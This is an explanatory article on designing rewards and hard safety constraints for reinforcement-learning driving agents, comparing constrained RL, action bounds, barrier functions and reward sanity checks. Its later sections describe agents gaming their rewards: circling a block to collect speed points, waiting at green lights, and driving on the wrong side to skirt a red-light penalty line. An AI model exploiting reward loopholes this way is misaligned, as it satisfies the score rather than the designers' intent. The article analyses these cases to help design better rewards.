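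Both methods should also apply the allowance for extra risk to the whole drive, not to each decision. A car that accepts an extra risk of 0.05 percentage points ten times a second could build up a large risk by the end of the drive.

### Fitting the order to human preferences

In *ScenicRules*, Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026) tested whether a ranking matches what people want. They wrote 19 rules and sorted them into seven groups, because 19 separate rules allow more than 10³⁵ orders. Safety-critical rules come first, followed by keeping to the correct part of the road, keeping clear of others, driving predictably and taking precautions. Progress and comfort come last.

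The team compared this ranking with human judgements from an existing dataset of 92 scenarios, in which people chose between pairs of possible paths. They left out progress and comfort because the data did not support them. The ranking agreed with the human preference in 80.9% of pairs. A random forest, a machine-learning model, reached 82.3% after training on such judgements. Individual people agreed with the overall preference only about 84% of the time, so there was little room to do better with one fixed ranking.

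Chang and colleagues then let the order of the rules vary between scenarios but always kept safety-critical rules on top. Agreement rose to 86.0%. This figure probably overstates the benefit, because the search picked the order that best matched the human judgements in the data.

In one scenario, several pedestrians walked close to the car. The default order favoured changing lanes to keep clear of them, but most people preferred the car to hold its course, since the pedestrians had caused the problem. Ranking predictability above clearance brought the order into line with that preference. A rule that separates violations caused by the car from those caused by others, as Censi and colleagues do for collisions, might achieve the same result without changing the order.

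The exact wording of a rule matters too. When the team checked whether the car's centre, rather than its whole body, was on the correct side of the road, 69 preferences changed and agreement fell by 2 percentage points.

### Tiers that allow exceptions

Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks*, use a ranking in model predictive control. Their controller plans the next three seconds, carries out the first tenth of a second and then plans again. Slack here means the amount by which a plan breaks a constraint. The controller squares each slack and multiplies it by a weight:

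| Tier | Weight |
|---|---|
| Safety | 100,000,000 |
| Traffic rules | 100,000 |
| Comfort | 100 |
| Efficiency | 1 |

Only the physical limits on steering, acceleration and speed are absolute. Hajieghrary and colleagues say that the weights produce a bias rather than a strict ranking. Because the slacks are squared, small violations add little to the penalty. A safety slack of 0.001 adds 100, the same as a comfort slack of 1. A strict ranking would need several optimisations in every cycle, which they considered too slow. Their controller usually finds a plan in about 28 milliseconds.

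They tested it in 150 simulated scenarios based on recorded traffic. It achieved 93.6% compliance with 16 safety and traffic rules, compared with 93.7% for replays of the human drivers and about 92% for two other planners.

The tiers seem to have helped. When the team gave every tier the same weight, the gap to the human drivers grew from 0.04 to 0.91 percentage points. Raising all four weights to 100 million widened it to 1.03 points, so stronger penalties without an order did not help. These differences are small, and the uncertainty range for the original gap alone runs from a deficit of 1.07 points to an advantage of 0.52. In a smaller test on 40 scenarios, however, compliance improved steadily as the team increased the separation between tiers and kept the average penalty strength fixed.

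The overall score also does not show that compliance fell for some rules while improving for others. Compliance fell by 2.9 points for staying on drivable surfaces and by 2.3 points for speed limits. These losses were concentrated in the scenarios where the controller strayed furthest from the human driver's path.

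## Enforcing hard constraints outside the reward

A designer can also take the safety requirement out of the hand-written reward. In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer sets a limit on how often the agent may crash, and the training software searches for a penalty that keeps the agent within that limit. Stricter methods block unsafe actions before the car carries them out, so the agent can't trade safety for reward.

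### A limit on the average cost

Constrained reinforcement learning keeps two separate totals. The reward measures things like progress and comfort, and the cost measures harm, for example 1 for each collision. The agent's task is to

maximise average reward, subject to average cost ≤ d

where d is the designer's limit. If the cost counts collisions and d is 0.02, the agent may crash once in 50 drives on average.

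According to *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025), the most common way to solve this problem is the Lagrangian method. It puts a price on the cost, called a Lagrange multiplier and written λ (lambda), and trains the agent on

training reward = reward − λ × cost

The software then repeats three steps:

1. Train the agent for a while with the current λ.
2. Measure the average cost over recent drives.
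3. Add η × (average cost − d) to λ, but never let λ fall below zero.

The constant η (eta) sets how fast the multiplier λ changes. Suppose λ is 50 points, η is 100 and the crash limit is 2% of drives. If the agent crashes on 12% of its drives, λ rises by 10 points to 60. Once the crash rate drops to 1%, λ falls by 1 point per round.

When the cost counts collisions, λ is a collision penalty that the software tunes. At any moment the agent has the same incentives as under a fixed penalty of that size, so the earlier calculations about swerving apply with λ in place of C.

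A fixed penalty always gives the agent some incentive to crash less. The Lagrange multiplier, however, keeps falling while the crash rate is below the limit, possibly to zero, so the agent has little incentive to become safer than the limit requires.

The multiplier λ can also swing back and forth. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the agent breaks the limit if λ reacts too slowly and becomes overcautious if λ reacts too strongly. One remedy is to adjust λ based on the current size of the violation, how quickly it is changing, and past violations. *Expert Knowledge-driven Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Racing* (2026) limits how fast a racing car turns and how far it slides sideways, and averages each cost over a recent window before updating the multipliers.

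Rare crashes make the problem worse. In the earlier example of one crash in 100,000 trips, about 99% of training batches contained no crash. If the limit were set at that rate and the agent crashed exactly that often, the multiplier would take about 99 small steps down for every large step up. The method therefore suits frequent costs, such as lane deviation, better than it suits collisions.

### Learning the weights for lane keeping

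Gao, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *CRLLK*, used the method to train a small camera-guided robot car on Duckietown, a miniature road system. The car earned reward for distance travelled, and the designers set two limits: an average of 5 cm from the lane centre and 0.02 collisions per drive. The software learned a multiplier for each:

training reward = distance − λ₁ × lane deviation − λ₂ × collisions

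It updated the multipliers and the policy at the same time, because fully training a policy for each multiplier setting would take too long in a detailed simulator. The paper's multiplier update has a minus sign, which would lower the penalty after a violation, but its objective requires a plus.

The team compared this with PPO trained on a fixed reward. They tested two versions of each method, one that chose from a short list of actions and one that could choose any value in a range. The table gives averages from simulated test drives, with 100 drives per method and two training runs.

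| | Limit | List of actions, learned weights | List of actions, fixed weights | Range of actions, learned weights | Range of actions, fixed weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from lane centre | 5 cm | 6.6 cm | 9.9 cm | 3.1 cm | 10.4 cm |
| Collisions per drive | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.34 |
| Reward for distance | none | 69.0 | 46.6 | 62.4 | 51.3 |

Learned weights gave better results on every measure, but the distances in the last two columns vary too much between runs to establish a gain. Both agents with learned weights crashed more often than the collision limit allowed, one more than eight times as often and the other two and a half times as often.

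The comparison also doesn't show that adjusting the weights is better in itself. The fixed weights may just have been poor, and a fixed reward with the multipliers' final values might have worked as well. In practice, adjusting the weights meant that nobody had to search for good ones. Gao and colleagues also ran the policy on a real robot around three courses, one with obstacles, and report that it drove smoothly.

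A designer can choose a limit in centimetres more easily than a weight. Because the limit applies to the average, the car can still leave its lane in an emergency. In the truck example, 4 seconds spent 3.5 metres from the lane centre add 14 cm to the average for a 100-second drive. If only one drive in ten meets a truck, the overall average rises by 1.4 cm.

### Collisions that an average limit allows

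For collisions, this flexibility is a weakness. An agent can crash every time it encounters a particular situation and still meet a limit of one crash in 50 drives, if that situation is rare enough. The limit also doesn't protect anyone during training, since the agent learns to avoid collisions by having them.

Hu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Long and Short-Term Constraints Driven Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, compared several methods in MetaDrive, a simulator that generates random road maps. The cost was 1 for each collision and 1 for leaving the lane.

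| Method | Drives completed | Cost per drive |
|---|---|---|
| PPO without a constraint | 71% | 15.25 |
| PPO with a multiplier | 63% | 2.56 |
| TRPO, a related algorithm, with a multiplier | 27% | 1.57 |
| A different multiplier for each state | 68% | 3.29 |
| Safety layer | 73% | 12.91 |
| Hu and colleagues' method | 91% | 1.31 |

Adding a multiplier to PPO cut its cost by 83% but also reduced the share of drives it completed. Hu and colleagues added a second multiplier, which penalises the agent when a network predicts danger within the next five steps. Their agent had the best results on both measures but still averaged more than one violation per drive. In some of its collisions at junctions and roundabouts, other vehicles hit it while it waited to give way.

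Agents trained with another method, which used a fixed multiplier, often left the lane to avoid other vehicles and so failed to finish. The cost function may have encouraged this. Leaving the lane ended the drive, while average costs as high as 15 suggest that drives continued after collisions. An agent could therefore avoid further costs by leaving the lane.

*A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026) explains that a multiplier that varies with the state is meant to enforce safety in each situation instead of on average. But the software must then learn a function instead of one number. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that this worsens the swings and can penalise safe states near dangerous ones.

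Some agents never get their cost down to the limit. *Seeing Before Colliding* (2026) trained three other constrained algorithms for a million steps on a simulated racing task with a cost limit of 25. All three met the limit at the easiest level and exceeded it at both harder levels, where one had an average cost of 133.

### Limiting the actions an agent can choose

To rule out a dangerous action, the software has to act between the policy and the car. De Cooman, Suykens and Ortseifen, in *Enforcing Hard State-Dependent Action Bounds on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, did this for a simulated motorway. Their agent chooses a target speed and a sideways position. At every step, the software calculates the highest speed from which the car could still stop in time if the vehicle ahead braked fully:

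highest speed = √(v² + 2 × b × (gap − minimum gap))

Here v is the speed of the vehicle ahead and b is the hardest braking either vehicle can manage. Suppose the car is 20 metres behind a stopped truck, can brake at 5 m/s² and must stay at least 2.5 metres away. Its highest permitted speed is √(2 × 5 × 17.5), or 13.2 m/s. At a gap of 5 metres the limit is 5 m/s, and at 2.5 metres it is zero.

The policy network outputs a number between −1 and 1, which the software scales to the permitted speed range, so no output corresponds to an unsafe speed. If that range is 0 to 13.2 m/s, an output of 0.5 means 9.9 m/s. The same braking test determines which sideways positions the car can take.

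In ten training runs, the agents with these bounds never crashed, even at the start, when their actions were close to random. Agents without bounds crashed throughout training. The bounded agents also learned faster, levelling off after about 200,000 steps instead of 800,000, and ended with higher rewards.

The guarantee assumes that the car reacts instantly, that all vehicles can brake equally hard and that the software detects every relevant vehicle. If the brakes take 0.3 seconds to respond, a car at 13.2 m/s covers about 4 metres before it slows. That is more than the 2.5-metre margin, so the car hits the truck at about 4 m/s.

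The method also permits only one continuous range of positions at a time. If the car could pass an obstacle on either side, the software has to pick one, and the agent can't choose the other even if it is better.

### Checking whole manoeuvres

*Learning to Drive Safely with Hybrid Options* (De Cooman and Suykens, 2025) applies the same braking test to manoeuvres that last several seconds, known as options. The agent can keep its speed and position, change speed by 2 m/s, or change lanes, which takes about 5 seconds. It can start a manoeuvre only if the car would pass the braking test all the way to the predicted end state, and the software aborts the manoeuvre if a later prediction fails the test. Emergency braking in the current lane is always available, so the agent never runs out of choices.

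The soft constraints stay in the reward, which penalises short following distances, the wrong speed, drifting from the lane centre and failing to keep right. The reward still includes a collision penalty, but the agent's safety does not depend on it.

In the best-performing version, the agent set its speed freely and chose its sideways movements from the list. No version crashed in training or testing, and neither did a bounded agent without options. Options mainly improved comfort. With them, lane changes consistently took about 5 seconds, while the agent without options often changed lanes too abruptly.

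Predefined manoeuvres also limit the situations a system can handle. Here a lane change requires a speed of at least 3 m/s, so a car that has stopped just behind a truck can't begin one.

### Correcting actions with barrier functions

Instead of restricting the choice in advance, a safety layer can let the agent propose any action and then correct it. Wang (2022), in *Ensuring Safety of Learning-Based Motion Planners Using Control Barrier Functions*, built one for motorway driving. A control barrier function, h, measures the remaining safety margin. For a vehicle ahead, it is the gap minus the extra distance the car would need to stop. The car is safe while h is zero or more, and the layer keeps it there by requiring

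rate of change of h ≥ −γ × h

In this formula, γ is a constant, usually 3 per second in Wang's system, and not the discount factor. At 3 per second, a margin of 10 metres may shrink by at most 30 metres per second, a margin of 1 metre by at most 3, and a margin of zero not at all.

Other functions cover vehicles behind and to the side, the edges of the lane or road, the speed limit and tyre grip. At each step, the layer finds the acceleration and turning rate that satisfy all of these limits and are closest to what the agent proposed. If the agent proposes accelerating at 1 m/s² and the limits require braking at 2 m/s² or more, the car brakes at 2 m/s².

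Wang trained agents on recordings from German motorways. In one version, the reward also subtracted points whenever the layer corrected the agent. The table shows the agents' results on other recordings and in SUMO, a simulator in which traffic reacts to the car.

| Agent | Collisions, recordings | Reached goal, recordings | Collisions, SUMO | Reached goal, SUMO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety layer | 3.1% | 83.4% | 0.9% | 88.0% |
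| Safety layer | 0% | 93.2% | 0% | 68.8% |
| Safety layer and correction penalty | 0% | 88.1% | 0% | 82.4% |
| Safety layer, removed for the test | 29.3% | 47.7% | 4.5% | 35.3% |
| Safety layer and correction penalty, layer removed for the test | 4.3% | 90.0% | 0.8% | 81.8% |

The layer prevented every collision, but the agent came to depend on it. Without the layer, the agent crashed on 29% of the recorded scenes, far more than an agent trained without one, because the layer had kept it from experiencing the results of its mistakes. The correction penalty largely solved this. It acts as a soft constraint on needing correction, so the agent learns to propose safe actions itself.

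A safety layer's effectiveness depends on how accurately it models danger. Wang derived the margins from the physics of braking. The safety layer in the MetaDrive comparison reduced the cost only slightly, from 15.25 to 12.91 per drive. Layers of that type typically use a learned linear estimate of how each action changes the cost, which may be too crude for traffic.

### Learned desires and a fixed planner

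Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua proposed a broader division of labour in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, the 2016 paper that showed that rare accidents make learning noisy. Their learned policy outputs "desires" instead of controlling the car directly. These are a target speed, a sideways position and an instruction for each nearby vehicle, such as to give way to it or go ahead of it.

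A conventional planner then turns these desires into a cost function and looks for the path that minimizes it while satisfying hard safety constraints. The planner isn't learned, so training can't weaken the constraints. In the truck example, the policy might output a desire to move into the next lane ahead of an approaching van. If every such path comes too close to the van, the planner rejects them all and the car waits.

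When the planner enforces the hard constraints, a poor policy makes the car slow or awkward but shouldn't make it unsafe. The reward needs to cover only comfort and progress, without a huge collision penalty. The difficult part becomes designing the planner's constraints, which must allow for whatever other drivers might do.

### When no action satisfies the constraint

Sometimes every available action breaks a constraint. If a lorry cuts in 5 metres ahead at a much lower speed, even full braking may not restore a safe distance immediately. A controller that accepts only plans satisfying every constraint then has no plan to follow.

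Wang's layer handles this by relaxing its constraints in order. It first stops enforcing a safe distance to the vehicle behind and requires only that the two vehicles don't collide. It also allows the car more than one step to return to a safe state, but keeps that time as short as possible.

Constraints can also conflict. *Infeasible optimization problems and the hierarchical augmented Lagrangian method in imitation learning* (2026) describes a toy car that learns from an expert controller. One constraint limits acceleration, including braking, and another requires braking for pedestrians. The expert hit a pedestrian in 18% of tests, and a car trained with only the acceleration limit hit one in 31%. Training with both constraints lowered the rate to 14% when they had equal priority and to zero when the pedestrian constraint ranked first.

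Many optimisation-based controllers avoid the problem with slack variables, like those in the tiered controller for ranked rules. These controllers penalise a plan that breaks a limit instead of rejecting it. For example, Schildbach and Pflughaupt's *AutoMPC* (2025), a tool that generates control software for automated vehicles, sets absolute limits on steering and acceleration but treats obstacles and lane boundaries as soft constraints, so the software can always produce a command.

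The AutoMPC penalty is zero inside the boundary and rises almost linearly beyond it. With a slope of 1,000 points per metre, crossing by 1 cm would add about 10 points, compared with 0.1 under a squared penalty like the tiered controller's. Schildbach and Pflughaupt smooth the corner where the penalty begins, so very small violations add little penalty, and they recommend building a safety margin into the boundaries.

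Baxter, Epureanu and colleagues (2026), in *High-Speed, All-Terrain Autonomy*, give a further reason for graded costs. Under a yes-or-no constraint, all violations count the same, so a planner has no reason to prefer clipping an obstacle to driving straight into it. Their off-road planner compares about 200,000 random steering plans at a time. Within 25 cm of an obstacle, it adds

cost per second = 1,000,000 × (1 − clearance ÷ 0.25)²

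with the clearance in metres. The cost is 1 million at the obstacle's edge and 4 million at 25 cm inside it, compared with 5 for each second of driving time. The planner therefore avoids obstacles almost regardless of delay and picks the smallest violation if it can't avoid one.

The argument is sound, but their trials don't test it, because the planner they compare against also uses graded costs. The smallest violation also isn't necessarily the least harmful, because this formula measures how far a wheel enters the obstacle, while the damage in a crash depends more on speed and on what the vehicle hits.

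Slack restores some of the trade-off that enforcement was meant to remove. The learned reward still can't offset a violation, but the planner's other cost terms can outweigh the slack penalty if the designer sets it too low.

### Guarantees, assumptions and progress

| Method | What it guarantees | What it assumes | Progress in tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lagrange multiplier | At most a limit on average cost, if training succeeds | Traffic resembles the training traffic | PPO completed 63% of drives instead of 71% |
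| Action bounds | The car can always stop in time | Instant reactions, equal brakes, all relevant vehicles detected | Higher reward than without bounds |
| Hybrid options | The same, checked over whole manoeuvres | The same, and that simple predictions hold during the manoeuvre | Similar to action bounds alone |
| Barrier functions | The car causes no collision | Instant reactions, equal brakes, other drivers obey the law | More goals reached in recordings, fewer in SUMO |
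| Slack variables | The controller always has a command | Penalties in the right proportions | Not compared with strict limits |

The crash-free results come from simulators that gave the software the exact positions and speeds of nearby vehicles. On a real road, a vehicle the sensors miss has no effect on the bounds or barriers, and the car may drive into it while satisfying every constraint.

More cautious assumptions make the guarantees hold more often, but they also slow the car down. If two cars are travelling at 30 m/s, react instantly and brake equally hard, the one behind needs only the minimum gap. If the designer assumes instead that the car in front can brake at 8 m/s² and the one behind at only 4 m/s², the car behind needs another 56 metres. In dense traffic, other drivers would keep moving into a gap that large, and the car would have to drop back each time.

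## Testing the reward before and after training

Designers can find many faults in a reward function before training by describing a few example drives, adding up the reward for each, and checking that the totals rank the drives as people would. Other faults appear only after training, once an agent has found behaviour that nobody thought to describe.

### Comparing drives on paper

Knox and colleagues include this comparison among eight sanity checks, and they used it to find that most of the rewards they tested rank driving halfway and then crashing above staying parked. The designer doesn't have to specify every steering movement. Knox and colleagues assume that the successful part of a drive incurs no avoidable penalties, that later rewards are not discounted, and that the route is 1 km long if a paper gives too little information to estimate its length. The comparison works only when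 people clearly agree on which of the two drives is better.

Take a 1,000-metre route with a speed limit of 10 m/s, where the software stops the drive after 200 seconds. Each second, the car receives the sum of four terms:

- plus 0.1 points for each m/s of speed
- minus 0.2 points for the time
- minus 1 point if it is outside its lane
- minus 20 points for a collision, which ends the drive

Arriving also ends the drive but earns no bonus. The table shows the return of six drives under this reward and after each of two repairs.

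| Drive | Human ranking | Original reward | Progress replaces speed | Collision penalty also raised to 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean trip at 10 m/s | 1 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Same trip with a 4-second swerve out of the lane | 2 | 76 | 76 | 76 |
| Crawls at 5 m/s and arrives after 200 seconds | 3 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Stays parked | 4 | −40 | −40 | −40 |
| Circles the block at 10 m/s for 200 seconds | 5 | 160 | −40 | −40 |
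| Crashes halfway | 6 | 20 | 20 | −110 |

A clean trip takes 100 seconds and earns 0.8 points per second. A car that circles the block earns points at the same rate but never reaches the destination, so it collects 160 points by the time limit. The speed term causes this because it rewards movement in any direction. The first repair replaces it with a term that adds 0.1 points for each metre the remaining route shortens and subtracts 0.1 points for each metre it lengthens, so the term sums to zero over a full loop.

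The crash still ranks above the parked car. A car has earned 40 points by the halfway mark, so a penalty above 80 would rank this crash below staying parked. But a car that crashes in the last metre has earned almost 80 points, so ranking every crash below staying parked takes a penalty of 120, and the second repair uses 150.

The reward now ranks a few certain outcomes acceptably, but that ranking doesn't show how much crash risk it allows. By the indifference test, setting out has the same expected reward as staying parked when 63% of trips end in a crash halfway, which is far too high a crash rate.

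The sums are also worth repeating with the discount factor used in training. With a factor of 0.99 per second, a crash at the end of the route returns about −5 points and staying parked about −17, so the crash wrongly ranks higher again. The penalty regains its full weight as the crash gets closer, so the agent still has a reason to brake, but the penalty does less to deter it from setting out.

Knox and colleagues also compare a car that always stops exactly halfway with one that completes half of its trips and cancels the rest before setting out. Under a reward for progress alone, both average half the points, but a commuter would much rather use the second car. Adding a bonus for arriving gives the second car a higher average score.

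### Missing, redundant and unstated parts

In the repaired table, the parked car and the circling car both score −40 because the reward has no term for the energy that circling wastes or the wear it causes. Knox and colleagues call this a missing attribute. Their example is a reward for progress that ignores passengers, which can produce harsh acceleration. Subtracting 0.001 points per metre driven would put the circling car 2 points below the parked one and take 1 point from a clean trip.

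The opposite fault is to count one outcome twice. If a reward penalises both collisions and repair costs, damage to the car counts under both terms. Deleting the collision term would leave out harm to people, and deleting the repair term would leave out ordinary wear. Knox and colleagues suggest splitting the collision term into harm to people and animals, damage to other objects, and damage to the car, then removing the last part, which the repair term already covers.

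Their check for an incomplete specification applies to the written description. Of ten papers they studied closely, only one fully stated its reward function, discount factor, termination conditions and step length. For the other nine, they had to get the missing details from the researchers. Without all four, a reader cannot calculate a table like the one above or tell how strongly a penalty deters the agent.

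Knox and colleagues treat these three faults as warnings that need a closer look, whereas a wrong ordering of drives is a definite flaw.

### What to record after training

A rising total reward is weak evidence that a car drives well. Under the original reward in the table, an agent that learned to circle would get twice the return of a perfect driver. If the software logged each term separately, the designer would see 200 points for speed, a 40-point loss for time and no arrivals.

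The policy should therefore be judged on measures separate from its reward, such as the share of routes completed, collisions per kilometre and red lights run. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends looking for a loophole when reward rises but real performance does not improve. It also advises checking that the car carries out the action the policy chose, and testing whether a simple scripted policy can reproduce any impossible behaviour, which would point to a fault in the simulator.

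The return is still worth reporting because it helps locate the fault. Of the eight papers with reward shaping that Knox and colleagues examined, only three reported it. In most of the eight, readers could not easily tell whether frequent crashes came from the reward or from incomplete learning.

To tell whether unwanted behaviour comes from the reward or from training, a designer can edit a recording of the behaviour just enough to remove it, then calculate the return for both versions. If the original drive scores higher, the reward probably has a loophole. If the corrected drive scores higher, the reward already favours the right behaviour and the agent has failed to learn it.

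*AI Finds A Way* (2026) sorts loopholes by the repair they need. The designer usually has to change the reward if the scoring is wrong, or the simulator if it allows something it should not, though the boundary between the two is fuzzy. The self-play study by Sisask and colleagues, from the University of Tartu, has a clear example of a simulator loophole. Their early agents took sharp curves at speeds no real car could manage, so the team limited tyre friction in the simulator.

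Unwanted behavior can also come from the agent's input rather than its reward. Jaeger and colleagues changed their reward so that the agent could choose its own lane, but it kept following the lane the route planner had chosen. The planned route was drawn on the agent's input image, and the agent had probably learned to steer by it. When they drew the route only inside junctions, the agent began to choose its own lanes but also took some wrong turns.

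### Waiting at green lights

Roach's habit of waiting at green lights comes from its speed term. *End-to-End Urban Driving by Imitating a Reinforcement Learning Coach* (2021), the paper that introduced Roach, gives the formula:

speed reward = 1 − |speed − desired speed| ÷ 6

with speeds in m/s. The desired speed is 6 m/s on a clear road, so standing at a green light earns nothing, while standing at a red one earns the same 1 point per step as perfect driving.

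Waiting therefore loses points only while the light is green. Suppose the light stays green for 5 seconds. At ten steps a second, with a discount factor of 0.99, a waiting car gives up about 39 of the 100 discounted points it could earn from then on. If it sets off and crashes at once, it loses all 100 and receives a small terminal penalty. Waiting scores higher when the chance of such a crash is above roughly 40%.

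A beginner may crash that often, but a competent driver does not. This may be why Jaeger and colleagues saw the habit early in training, after about 2 million steps, and why it later disappeared in many runs.

Adding a constant to the speed term would not help, because perfect driving and standing at a red light would still earn the same reward. Rewarding only progress, as Jaeger and colleagues do, removes this loophole.

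Roach's designers reported two other effects of the same speed term. Hand-written rules detect the obstacles that lower the desired speed. On multi-lane roads, these rules also detected vehicles in neighbouring lanes, so Roach learned to slow down for them. The rules searched only a sector of about 40 degrees, which missed vehicles and pedestrians on the right, and Roach tended to collide after right turns. The designers proposed either a better detector or a reward calculated directly from the simulation state.

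### Driving around the red line

Sisask and colleagues trained agents on a map of Tartu, Estonia, and tested them in CARLA, where the agents ran many red lights. The team watched recordings of 110 violations by one agent and found two causes.

In about 16% of the cases, the agent avoided the red-light penalty by driving on the wrong side of the road. The training simulator represents a traffic light as a coloured line across the lane entering the junction and penalises a car for crossing the line while it is red. The line does not extend across the oncoming lane, so the agent could drive around it.

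The red-light term causes the detour because it penalises touching a line instead of entering the junction on red. The other terms do little to discourage it. A car facing against the direction of a lane loses at most about 0.025 points per step, so it loses at most 0.5 points for two seconds in the oncoming lane, half the largest penalty for crossing the line on red.

Sisask and colleagues suggest adding a penalty for driving through a junction while the light is red. It would need an exception for cars that entered on green, because they must be able to clear the junction. Extending the line across the whole road would be simpler, but it would also penalise oncoming cars leaving the junction unless the software checked their direction.

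GIGAFLOW's agents committed very few such violations in the same tests, and the reason is unclear. As far as Sisask and colleagues know, GIGAFLOW modelled traffic lights and the associated penalty in much the same way.

The other 84% or so came from a mismatch between the training rule and CARLA's rule. In training, a car broke the rule only if its body overlapped the line while the light was red. CARLA also counts a violation if the light turns red after the car has crossed the line but before it has fully entered the junction. The agents had no reason to avoid this. Using CARLA's rule in training would remove the mismatch, but an extra penalty aimed at the oncoming lane would not. The violation rate alone could not have distinguished the two problems.

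### Failures with no term behind them

The agents also ignored many stop signs. Their reward has no term for stopping, because the Tartu map does not distinguish stop signs from the much more common give-way signs. Sisask and colleagues watched 117 of these violations:

- In 62%, there was no other vehicle that the agent had to deal with.
- In 24%, the agent did give way, but stopped before or after the sign.
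- In 14%, it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation.

A separate label for stop signs and a penalty for not stopping would address most of these cases. A term for giving way is harder to write, and the team has not found a general way to calculate whether a car has given way.

The team also tested whether the agents used the signs. In 63 staged encounters, one car approached on a main road and another from a side road with a stop line. There were no collisions, but the car on the main road gave way 59% of the time, even though it had priority. Hiding the stop lines from the agents changed the outcome in only one encounter, so the agents had learned to avoid each other without learning who should go first.

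At pedestrian crossings, they stopped for 39% of waiting pedestrians. When a pedestrian was already crossing, they usually passed behind, but passed in front in 15% of cases.

Inspection can also show that the simulator contributed to a failure. In Waymax, a simulator built on recorded traffic, the team examined 56 failures. In 20% of them, another vehicle had appeared directly in front of the agent's car or inside it. Another 45% involved driving too close to the road edge, clipping it with the rear of the car, or leaving too little room when passing. The reward penalises contact with the road edge or another vehicle but has no graded term for clearance, which may have contributed to the latter group.

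Because each agent received its own random penalty weights, the team could also check whether the weights affected behavior. Vehicles with a low weight for leaving the road left it more often, but weights above 0.25 (the maximum was 1) brought no further improvement. A designer would therefore have little reason to raise that penalty above 0.25.

### Tuning by trial and error

The obvious next step after finding a fault is to adjust the weights, retrain and see whether the car drives better. All eight research teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had designed their rewards this way. Knox and colleagues think this may be why they found no blatant loopholes in published driving rewards, since the designers would have noticed and fixed them.

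They still object to the practice. A reward function defines the problem, and in principle a designer should not change the problem to suit one attempt at solving it. The tuned weights may also work only with the algorithm, training time and roads used for tuning. Designers probably train for longer once they have settled on a reward, so the final agent may exploit weaknesses in it that did not show up in the short trial runs. Comparisons between algorithms also become unfair, because the reward suits the one used during tuning.

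Jaeger and colleagues' CARLA experiments support part of this argument. Roach's reward outperformed theirs with small mini-batches but failed with larger ones, so a designer who tuned only on small mini-batches would have kept the wrong reward.

Knox and colleagues accept trial and error for designing reward shaping, which is part of the solution method rather than the problem definition, provided the designer keeps it separate from the true reward. They also accept it for correcting the reward when an agent's behaviour changes the designer's understanding of what the reward should measure. The extra red-light penalty seems to qualify as such a correction, since the detours showed that the reward did not measure running a light. Raising the lane weight merely because one algorithm learned slowly would not qualify.

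The distinction is sound but hard to apply, because a designer can say that almost any adjustment reflects a better understanding of the task. This is harder to do if the designer writes down the reason for each change and recalculates the table of drives. Testing the final reward with a second algorithm and on unfamiliar roads would show whether it had been tuned too narrowly.

### Testing with unfamiliar drivers

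An agent also needs testing among drivers it did not train with. Agents trained by self-play crash far more often in other traffic than among copies of themselves, and Distelzweig and colleagues found that more training did not close this gap. When they tested saved versions of their agents across 100 billion steps of experience, the collision rate with rule-driven traffic did not steadily improve.

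The benchmark score is separate from the training reward. A drive scores zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the road or fails to reach its goal. Otherwise, the score depends on comfort, alignment with the lane and distance from the lane's centre. The table gives average scores out of 100 in 1,000 busy scenarios.

| Planner | Copies of the self-play agent | Rule-driven traffic | Replayed human drivers |
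|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play agent, simple reward | 59 | 45 | 37 |
| Rule-based planner | 29 | 24 | 21 |
| Combination of the two | 74 | 57 | 52 |

The combined planner uses rule-based paths until they all score zero, then switches to the learned agent. It scored highest in all three kinds of traffic, but its score still fell by 22 points between the first column and the last. The self-play agent's score fell by the same amount but stayed well above the rule-based planner's in these scenarios.

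The choice of test matters as much as the choice of traffic. On nuPlan's usual test set, the rule-based planner scored 92 and the self-play agent scored 67, partly because the agent's reward had no comfort term. Distelzweig and colleagues argue that lane following and collision checks are enough to do well on this test set. Their own benchmark does not yet include traffic lights or stop signs, so it could not reveal the red-line loophole.

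In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) deliberately used a minimal reward of 1 point for reaching the goal and minus 1 for a collision or leaving the road. Their self-play agent collided in 1.0% of cases when driving with copies of itself and 2.7% when driving among replayed human drivers, where it was at fault in 2.1%.

The agent also drove aggressively and finished drives in only 38 steps on average. The reward did not include speed, but discounting was enough to make the agent hurry.

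Instead of adding reward terms, Cornelisse and colleagues trained a second network to imitate 30 minutes of human driving. They then trained a new agent by self-play, penalizing it whenever its choice of actions differed from the imitator's. Its at-fault collision rate among replayed drivers fell to 0.7%, and its drives lengthened to 64 steps. In a comparison of crash severity, the share of at-fault collisions with a change in velocity above 15 mph fell from 23.3% to 2.0%. However, the agent left the road more often, in 1.4% of cases instead of 0.6%.

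Agents trained directly among replayed drivers instead did worse among copies of themselves, causing collisions in 0.8–1.2% of cases, compared with 0.2–0.3% among replays. An agent therefore needs at least one test in traffic it did not train with.

Replays are an imperfect test because the recorded cars do not react to the agent, although counting only at-fault collisions partly corrects for this. In the 200 hardest scenarios, the at-fault rate of the agents trained with human data rose to between 2.1% and 2.8%, partly because replayed cars cut in too sharply for any driver to avoid them. Cornelisse and colleagues do not settle how well results from replays and rule-driven traffic transfer to real roads.
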